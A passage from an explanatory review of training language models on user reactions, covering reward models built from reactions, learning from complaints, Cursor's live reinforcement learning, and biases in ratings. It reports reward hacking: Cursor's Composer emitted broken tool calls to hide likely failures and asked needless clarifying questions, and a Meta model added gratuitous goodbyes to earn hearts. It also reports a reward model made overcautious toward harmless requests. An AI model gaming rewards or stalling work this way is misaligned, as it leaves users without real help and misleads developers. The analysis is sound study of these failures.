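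After two rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test of difficult real requests. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares replies with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 38% to 47%. The 491 initial pairs account for over half of the AlpacaEval gain but little of the WildBench gain. An alternative method, SPIN, which used the replies that satisfied users as fixed positive examples, lowered the WildBench score to 37.9, perhaps because some of those replies were worse than what the model could already write.

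DRIFT assumes that the new reply is better than the old one without checking. That assumption is often reasonable, since the model has seen the user's complaint. But the rejected replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, so DRIFT may partly train the model to write less like those versions, whatever users thought of them. A useful control would treat replies that users liked as the rejected ones. Liu and colleagues (2025) had mixed results when they trained models to imitate improved replies instead.

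Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a similar method with two additions. They summarized each user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences, and trained the model to take it into account. They also used a conventional reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original reply. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 73% of the time.

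The training improved the win rate on the researchers' user-based test by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. The researchers also had the model write new replies without seeing the old reply or the user's feedback. This raised the win rate on the same test from 32.5% to 46.3%, while using the feedback raised it to 52.0%, so about 70% of the improvement was possible without the feedback. The feedback helped, but selecting good replies seems to have helped more.

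Labels can also personalize an assistant without changing the language model. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, scored a user's next message by its keywords. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lowered the score, while "thanks" and "continue" raised it. The score changed which of the user's stored preferences the system retrieved for later replies. In tests with simulated users, the main benefit was less effort for the user rather than many more problems solved.

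### Predicting reactions with a reward model

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 replies from WildChat. They used another language model to sort each user's reaction into one of four levels: rejection (1), correction (2), engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). They discarded most reactions that were too ambiguous to classify.

The usual Bradley-Terry loss compares two replies, but here each reply has its own level, y. The reward model estimates the probability that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss is:

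L = −Σₖ [I(y > k) · log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k))]

The sum runs over k = 1, 2 and 3, and I(y > k) is 1 if the level is above k and 0 otherwise. The final score is:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For instance, if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reply scores 2.7, between a correction and engagement. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number is meaningful by itself. However, it predicts reactions only for users who react clearly, because the researchers left out most of the others.

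The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, chose correct replies over stylish but wrong ones 69.7% of the time on a difficult test, while the best conventional reward model tested did so 62.8% of the time. On a more general test, WildReward scored 86%, below the best conventional model's 95%. Training on ten times as many users gave better results, even with the same total amount of data.

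Users sometimes complain when an assistant is right to refuse. Peng and colleagues searched for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. In a test with a smaller version of the reward model WildReward, the corrections raised how often it preferred refusals of harmful requests from 29% to 90%. But they also made the model too cautious about harmless requests, lowering its accuracy at preferring helpful answers from 97% to 72%.

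Han and colleagues tested a reward model on live users. They trained the model, called P[Love], on a million replies from Meta's chatbot, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. A reply without a heart counted as 0, even if the user had liked it. Replies can still be compared, because some kinds get hearts more often than others. Across ten versions of the chatbot, P[Love] scores correlated strongly (0.95) with changes in the actual rate of hearts.

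The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on P[Love]. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.7% |
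| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, an increase of 28% means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The trained models sounded more cheerful, and the biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned from this to say goodbye even in conversations that weren't ending.

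Both trained versions also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" This may not mean that users dislike such questions, because hearts tend to come at the end of conversations and a closing question keeps the conversation going. A reward given when the user sends another message could have increased the number of these questions, even if users felt the same way about them.

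Jin and colleagues also tried a reward model that was given a description of each user. The language model wrote 64 replies to each request, and the reward model picked the best and worst for training. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, half preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a single standard of length would suit many people badly.

### Learning from the text itself

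A label records that a reply was bad, but the user's words or edits may show how to improve it. The simplest approach is to imitate what the user ends up with. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with code completion at Tencent Cloud. When the model suggests code, the software records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the completion the model should have suggested. Another language model trims this completion to a suitable length. If there is nothing between them, the model is trained to suggest nothing.

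The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making only easy suggestions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the share of code written by the model also rose, from 36% to 41%. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer keeps may be a temporary compromise. The data don't distinguish a quick fix she plans to replace from a finished solution.

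A user who dislikes a reply usually complains instead of writing a better one. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's ability to interpret these complaints. They show the model the original request together with the user's next message, and compute how likely it would now be to write each part of its earlier reply. They then train the model towards these new probabilities, so that next time it won't need the complaint. They call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

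Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token yᵢ, the training signal is:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, o is the user's next message, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before token i. A is positive if the user's message makes token i more likely and negative if it makes it less likely, and training raises or lowers the model's probability of writing that token accordingly.

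In the researchers' example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The table works through the calculation with invented probabilities:

| Token | Before the complaint | After the complaint | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.05 | −2.77 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
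| is | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The complaint is about the extra words, not the answer, so "YES" keeps its high probability or gains a little. The comma gets the largest penalty because the reply should have ended there. "Water" is also less appropriate, but its penalty is smaller because the calculation takes the comma as given, and something has to follow it. "Is" and "wet" complete a sentence the model has already begun, so the complaint hardly changes their probabilities. The full stop becomes slightly more likely because it ends the unwanted sentence.

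After the update, the model is less likely to put a comma after "YES" in a similar situation and more likely to stop there. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the largest penalties fall on informal words such as "Hey".

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies, IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. ArenaHard has one set of difficult problems, mainly in math and coding, and one of creative writing tasks. The table shows scores before and after training:

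| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard problems | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

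Qwen3-4B's score on hard problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8, the only decline of more than 0.1 points, but the same model had the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Most of the other changes were small. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model is good at interpreting complaints, which smaller models may not be. The improvement can't come from copying the recorded replies, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

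WildFeedback contains mostly conversations with clear feedback. When trained on a random sample from WildChat instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but by less, and its score on hard problems fell by 0.6 points. The method works fairly well on unselected conversations because an unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities. For example, when a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the training signal is close to zero.

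The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's replies more than 85% of the time. The researchers also wrote a profile of a simulated user who disliked replies that open with praise or end by offering more help. Simulated users state their objections far more reliably than real users, so learning from a real person would probably take longer.

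Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the method to Boltzmann-rational choice. If users choose their next message this way and the model follows Bayes' rule, then on average the training signal for the whole reply equals the user's reward minus a normalizing term. The researchers call these assumptions idealized and warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to make the model misbehave.

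It is also unclear whether the user who wanted only "YES" or "NO" would like short answers to everything, or only when she asks for them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or for no lasting change.

### Training every few hours at Cursor

Most of these studies used old conversations, often with a different model. Cursor instead trains on reactions to the current version of its model and releases the updated version the same day. The company started with Tab, its autocomplete feature. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

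0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions would then be about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mostly dropped suggestions that users would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

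1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights to favour behaviour that earned higher rewards.
4. It tests the new version for serious regressions, and releases it if there are none.

The short cycle avoids the outdated training data that hampered the Pong player. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much difference users would notice.

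The training also rewarded two ways of avoiding penalties. One was to produce broken tool calls. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time averages −0.4 per genuine attempt, while a broken call incurs no penalty. Each penalty makes genuine attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

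The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it couldn't lose any reward for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were probably useful, but the incentive to ask them never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not intervened. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate of editing.

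Giving no reward for inaction had worked well in Tab, because when a guess is uncertain, it is often best to show nothing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants the bug fixed. A model that keeps asking questions instead inconveniences the user, and the reward function did not account for this.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, because every step from data collection to reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that it is also harder to hide, because real users are trying to get work done and are less likely to tolerate it, whereas a simulation just gives the model a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, they argue, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack shows developers a flaw to fix.

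Some evidence supports this. Programmers can often tell when code doesn't work, and Tab's users rejected bad suggestions often enough to train a more selective model. WildReward was better than conventional reward models at rejecting stylish wrong answers, which suggests that users' reactions can teach a reward model to resist some superficial tricks.

However, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking happens when it doesn't, and in those cases a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better model. In one of Cursor's own examples, users surely noticed some of the broken tool calls, but their reactions couldn't affect the reward because the company was discarding that data. In another, the reward favoured asking clarifying questions, and Cursor found the behaviour by tracking how often the model edited code.

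Meta's experiment is stronger evidence against the argument. The version of the chatbot that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts from real users. Most of the extra hearts may have been for its cheerful tone, so we can't conclude that people liked the needless goodbyes. But the researchers found the problem by reading the replies, not from the hearts, and a developer who looked only at hearts would have chosen this version.

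Cheating can sometimes be detected in simulations too. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that the company also found unexpected reward hacking in artificial programming tasks. In both settings, developers found problems by examining something other than the reward.

Real users are most likely to expose cheating when they can see the failure and the developer records their response to it. *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only if she can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. A programmer can run a test, but someone who asks about a medicine may thank the assistant for a wrong answer that sounds confident. Cursor expects its users to review Composer's work less often as tasks get longer, but to judge a complete result when they do. They should then notice unfinished work more easily, though they may find it harder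 to spot a shortcut among hours of changes.

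## How reliably can dissatisfaction be read from what users do?

A developer who learns from users' reactions has to recognize dissatisfaction in the messages people send and estimate how many dissatisfied people sent nothing. Better software can help with the first task but not much with the second, because there is no message to analyse.

### Detecting displeasure in a message

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested automatic detection of dissatisfaction against users' own reports. They used 107 English conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them, and tried to identify which user messages came straight after such a reply. These made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

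The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that follow a dissatisfying reply, and recall is the share of all messages following a dissatisfying reply that the program flags. As the program flags more messages, recall rises and precision usually falls. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect program scores 100%, and one that ranks messages at random scores about 17.8%, the base rate.

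A small language model trained on part of the data scored highest, at 33%, about 15 points above the base rate. GPT-5.1, which had instructions but no training for the task, scored 26% from the user's message alone. The small model scored 32% when it saw only the assistant's reply, so seeing what the user wrote next added little to its score.

Comparing a message with the user's previous one sometimes made dissatisfaction much easier to detect. One program, which looked for unusual messages, improved from 20% to 33% when it had both messages. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret alone but is clearly a complaint when read after the request. The method also picked up changes in style, but it missed users who complained by repeating themselves. One user who had asked for "10 more" unusual uses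 for a brick disliked the list and wrote "5 more", which was too similar to the earlier message to stand out. In Polish, Spanish and Japanese, including the previous message gave no consistent benefit, but these samples contained only 6 to 26 conversations each.

More context can also mislead a program. Showing GPT-5.1 the assistant's replies lowered its overall score from 26% to 20%, barely better than chance. In another conversation, the assistant explained how to write a search function, and the user replied with a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 took the change of topic as a sign of displeasure, although the user had not marked the reply as dissatisfying. Unhappy users sometimes change the subject, but so do users who got what they needed and have another question.

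Dissatisfaction looks much easier to detect when the standard is what a reader can see in the text. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, scored 79% on the same kind of measure, using messages that an annotator had labelled. They had deliberately collected many dissatisfied messages, which raises the score, so the gap between 79% and 33% exaggerates the difference in difficulty. But an annotator can label only the displeasure that users express, whereas Saito and colleagues were looking for displeasure that users felt but may not have expressed.

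*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) used a language model to classify the sentiment of messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant. The model's labels matched those of human readers 85% of the time for negative messages and 75% for neutral ones. The model had at first mistaken pasted error logs for anger, so the researchers had it separate the logs from what the developers had written.

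Human readers don't always agree either. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nam and colleagues' two readers reached 0.72. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, annotators in an OpenAI study reached only 0.13 when they judged the quality of interactions in 149 conversations, so a program trained on labels like those would have little to learn from.

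### How much feedback a classifier finds

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, noting whether it contained feedback of any kind. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. Feedback was more common later in a conversation:

| User message | LMSYS, share with feedback | WildChat, share with feedback |
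|---|---|---|
| Second | 58% | 88% |
| Third | 81% | 80% |
| Fourth | 76% | 90% |
| Fifth or later | 96% | 99% |

Little of the feedback was praise. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, and every WildChat conversation in the sample had at least two user messages.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the feedback. Its precision was 61.1% and its recall 35.9%. To turn these percentages into counts, we need to know how many messages contained feedback. The hand labels imply 83%, but at that rate the program would have raised about 190 false alarms per 1,000 messages, when only about 170 messages contained no feedback. The published figures therefore don't quite fit together. Liu and colleagues also report that 42% of the program's decisions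 were correct, which fits a base rate of about 67%. With that assumption, the counts for 1,000 messages are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 241 | 429 | 670 |
| No feedback | 153 | 177 | 330 |
| Total | 394 | 606 | 1,000 |

The program misses nearly two thirds of the feedback. If 67% of messages contain feedback, 394 messages chosen at random would include about 264 that do, which is more than the program found. Its precision is therefore below the base rate, and it would still be below if the base rate were 83%. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer can't tell whether a classifier is useful from its precision alone.

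### When real feedback points the wrong way

Even when a program detects praise correctly, training on that praise may reward the model for something the developer doesn't want. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that led to praise and 1,000 random requests from each collection, and measured their toxicity with an automatic tool. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further.

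In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, so users may often have been praising good answers to difficult questions. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints were about what the model had written rather than about refusals.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints help in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had led to complaints, either from the request alone or with the complaint in view. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies. As a control, they did the same with replies to random requests. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench's requests are longer and more complex. With requests from WildChat, the scores were:

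| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with complaints in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, the one that used the complaints scored highest on the short questions and lowest on the complex ones. It left Vicuna with a lower score on complex requests than before training. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on random requests produced most of the same improvement. When the requests came from LMSYS, using the complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral on short questions, and it again gave the lowest scores on the complex requests in WildBench.

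Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. This could help with a vague question but hurt when the instructions are already clear. If so, even a sincere, correctly detected complaint can lead to worse replies for other users.

### Who doesn't react

All these detection methods need a follow-up message from the user. Saito and colleagues started with 157 English conversations but had to drop 50, nearly a third, because the user left straight after a dissatisfying reply. The researchers knew about that dissatisfaction only because the users had agreed to label the replies. In Nam and colleagues' data, a third of conversations consisted of a single request, so they also contained no reaction.

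Users who keep talking to a chatbot often don't complain about its errors. See and Manning studied a chatbot that talked with Alexa customers in the United States in 2019 and 2020. They checked 100 random exchanges and found chatbot errors in 53. Only eight of those 53 users (15%) expressed dissatisfaction immediately. Some instead explained things to the chatbot, such as what it means to clean a room. The chatbot was primitive by today's standards and the sample was small, but a developer who relied on such complaints to find errors would have missed most of them.

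Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to respond to an error with criticism or by ending the conversation, so those who complained were not a random sample of those who encountered an error. Objections about privacy also depended heavily on the person, and some users were suspicious even of ordinary questions, such as what they were doing that day. A complaint may therefore reflect earlier problems or the user's own sensitivities more than the latest reply.

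Feedback buttons capture even fewer reactions. The developers in Nam and colleagues' study rated only 0.6% of turns, while the sentiment classifier found a positive or negative signal in about 8%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that people may be more likely to rate very good or very bad interactions. But some of the worst problems may go unrated. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that some participants given scenarios with serious problems, such as a harmful reply, at first skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report the problem. This was especially common among those who thought the buttons only recorded a vote.

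The evidence on which users stop using an assistant is weaker. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, so the tone of a user's messages is a poor predictor of whether they will stop using it.

### Why more ratings don't remove the bias

Selection bias arises when the people who react differ from those who don't in the very thing a developer wants to measure. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 replies, of which 80% satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 1% of replies and dissatisfied users rate 5%, and everyone rates honestly. The developer receives 800 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, so only 44% of ratings are positive. In general:

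share of positive ratings = q·r⁺ / (q·r⁺ + (1 − q)·r⁻)

Here q is the true share of satisfying replies, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users give a rating. The thumbs-up share of ratings equals q only if r⁺ and r⁻ are the same. With a million replies, the developer would get 8,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, so the share would still be 44%. A larger sample reduces random error, but, as Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025), it doesn't reduce bias from self-selection or nonresponse.

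The developer can't detect the bias from the counts either. If only 44% of replies were satisfying and everyone rated 1.8% of them, the developer would receive the same 800 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe this as a problem with two equations and three unknowns. The developer knows the numbers of positive and negative ratings, but not q, r⁺ or r⁻.

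In a simulation, 62.5% of replies were good but only 26.2% of ratings were positive. Adjusting for differences in how often people rate each topic raised the estimated share of good replies to only about 36%, because dissatisfied users were still more likely to give a rating within each topic. Adding rough assumptions about r⁺ and r⁻, the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings, raised the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

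This is a real improvement, but it depended on favourable assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users typically rate about 7% of replies, which was also the average rate in the simulation. A developer would have to get that figure elsewhere. They also cite a real product where 34% of ratings were positive but the true quality was 83%. That figure comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the new paper doesn't test it.

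### When comparisons still work

A developer may not need to know the true level of satisfaction, only whether a new version is better than the old one. If the bias is constant, ratings can answer that question. Dividing the positive ratings by the negative ones gives:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = [q / (1 − q)] × [r⁺ / r⁻]

If r⁺ and r⁻ are the same for both versions, the last term cancels out when the developer compares them. A large sample can then reveal a small difference between the versions, even though both estimates are wrong. The table compares the original assistant with two new versions, each giving 100,000 replies. Satisfied users rate 1% of replies in all three versions.

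| Version | Satisfying replies | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |
| Better | 85% | 5% | 850 | 750 | 53% |
| Worse but more apologetic | 78% | 3.5% | 780 | 770 | 50% |

The better version gets a better rating. The positive share exaggerates the improvement, rising by 9 points when satisfaction rose by 5, but thumbs-down and dissatisfying replies both fall by a quarter. The apologetic version also looks better, although it satisfies fewer people, because its manner makes dissatisfied users less likely to press the thumbs-down button, so the bias is no longer constant.

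See and Manning trained a model to predict which of a chatbot's replies would dissatisfy users. Across different conversations, its predictions didn't correlate significantly with the chatbot's errors and depended more on the conversation so far, including whether the user was already unhappy. Comparing possible replies to the same message removed the bias from the user's mood, which was the same for every reply. When the model chose among 20 such replies, an evaluator preferred its choice to a random alternative 46% of the time and preferred the alternative 36% of the time.

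The bias can change in more ways between versions of a product. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that response rates depend on the feedback buttons, so developers can reuse their estimates across versions as long as the interface stays the same. Their simulation doesn't test this claim, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Users may become quicker to complain as an assistant improves, just as people needlessly corrected the good robot arm more often than the poor one. A new version might also make subtler mistakes that users don't notice. The mix of users can change too, as new ones arrive and dissatisfied ones leave.

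Randomly assigning users to the two versions at the same time solves some of these problems, because both groups start with the same mix of people and the same buttons. It doesn't help if one version changes how willing people are to complain, as the apologetic one does. To detect that, the developer can ask a random sample of users about the latest reply they received, whether or not they reacted to it. If all of them answered, 400 users would be enough to estimate the 80% satisfaction rate to within about 4 percentage points, while the 1,800 volunteered ratings in the example were off by 36. In practice some users will ignore the question, and if dissatisfied users are more likely to answer, the estimate will have the same bias, though a smaller one.

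## Do ratings express settled and shared preferences?

A developer who pays raters, or gets a whole sample of users to answer a question, no longer has to guess what a missing response means. But people also answer questions on which they have no opinion, and two people with firm opinions may give opposite answers. Fitting a single score to each of the model's replies makes most sense if raters have stable preferences and largely share them.

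### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question twice, months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contain non-attitudes too, especially when raters judge unfamiliar or value-laden matters.

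Raters may also construct a preference on the spot, using whatever considerations come to mind. The preference is real at that moment but may not last. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. People sometimes choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher score.

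A stable answer can still mislead a developer if the rater understood the question differently from how the developer meant it. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They may then disagree about a reply to someone who has lost a job, even if they want the same things from an assistant. Asking them again won't expose the problem, because each will give the same answer as before. The developer has to ask the raters how they understood the question, and may then need to rewrite it.

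### Testing raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two published collections. In one of them, PRISM, people scored language models' replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 136 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, about a fifth of the pairs they compared. However, only 65 of these pairs had identical replies, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different replies.

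In 44 of the pairs, the request, the reply and the model were the same. One rater scored the same friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so their finding that greetings produce non-attitudes follows largely from their method. The 44 cases are examples of instability, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

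The other collection, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often this happens. Its 100 raters scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. One researcher judged that three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. The same person's ratings of such a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

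Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens if a developer removes the inconsistent raters. They counted a rater as inconsistent if her ratings varied as much within themes, such as self-harm, as across randomly chosen requests. According to the paper's summary, removing these raters moves average ratings by over 13 points and reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

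The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent raters, who judged requests more harmful, and the less consistent ones, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. When the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request, the majority verdict changed on 17 requests with only consistent raters and on 11 with only inconsistent ones. Together, these 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 requests, so the published figure may combine the two comparisons. If so, removing inconsistent raters would reverse about 11% of verdicts.

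It is also unclear whether the remaining raters are better. Suppose one person rates every request about self-harm at 90, while another gives 5 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for methods. The second person distinguishes between the requests, but her ratings vary more within this theme, so this measure could count her as less consistent. That might explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way improves reward models.

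Showing raters some items twice is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend letting raters say they are unsure.

### Choices that people don't recognize

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choice was swapped for the reply they had rejected. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and explained some of their choices. Four times per worker, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected reply and described it as the worker's choice. Workers failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none.

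Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. Wu's raters often confidently justified the reply they had rejected. One rater chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it said Lucifer was a planet.

This is good evidence that raters' explanations don't reliably reflect why they chose as they did, but weaker evidence that they had no preference. The page showed only one reply, so workers had to remember the other, and they may have trusted the website over their own memory. Researchers could test stability directly by showing workers the same pair again and checking whether they make the same choice. The 91% also doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because nobody swaps raters' choices in ordinary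 data collection.

Wu separately measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on about 160,000 comparisons Anthropic had published, after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of the pairs. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies fell by half for a model with 86 million parameters when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for a model with 2 billion parameters when 32.6% were wrong.

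Accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell much more slowly. With 10% of labels swapped, it dropped by only 0.9 points, because swapping labels can shrink the reward gap between two responses without reversing their order. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, which gives a reward gap of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry model. If 30% of the labels are then swapped, A wins only 66% of the recorded comparisons and the gap shrinks to 0.7, but A still ranks above B. A developer who checks only the ranking could miss most of the change.

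A developer can compensate for a smaller gap by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But wrong labels also made the reward models worse at choosing replies. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 requests, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped. With half of them swapped, selection was no better than picking at random, although the scores the corrupted model gave its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

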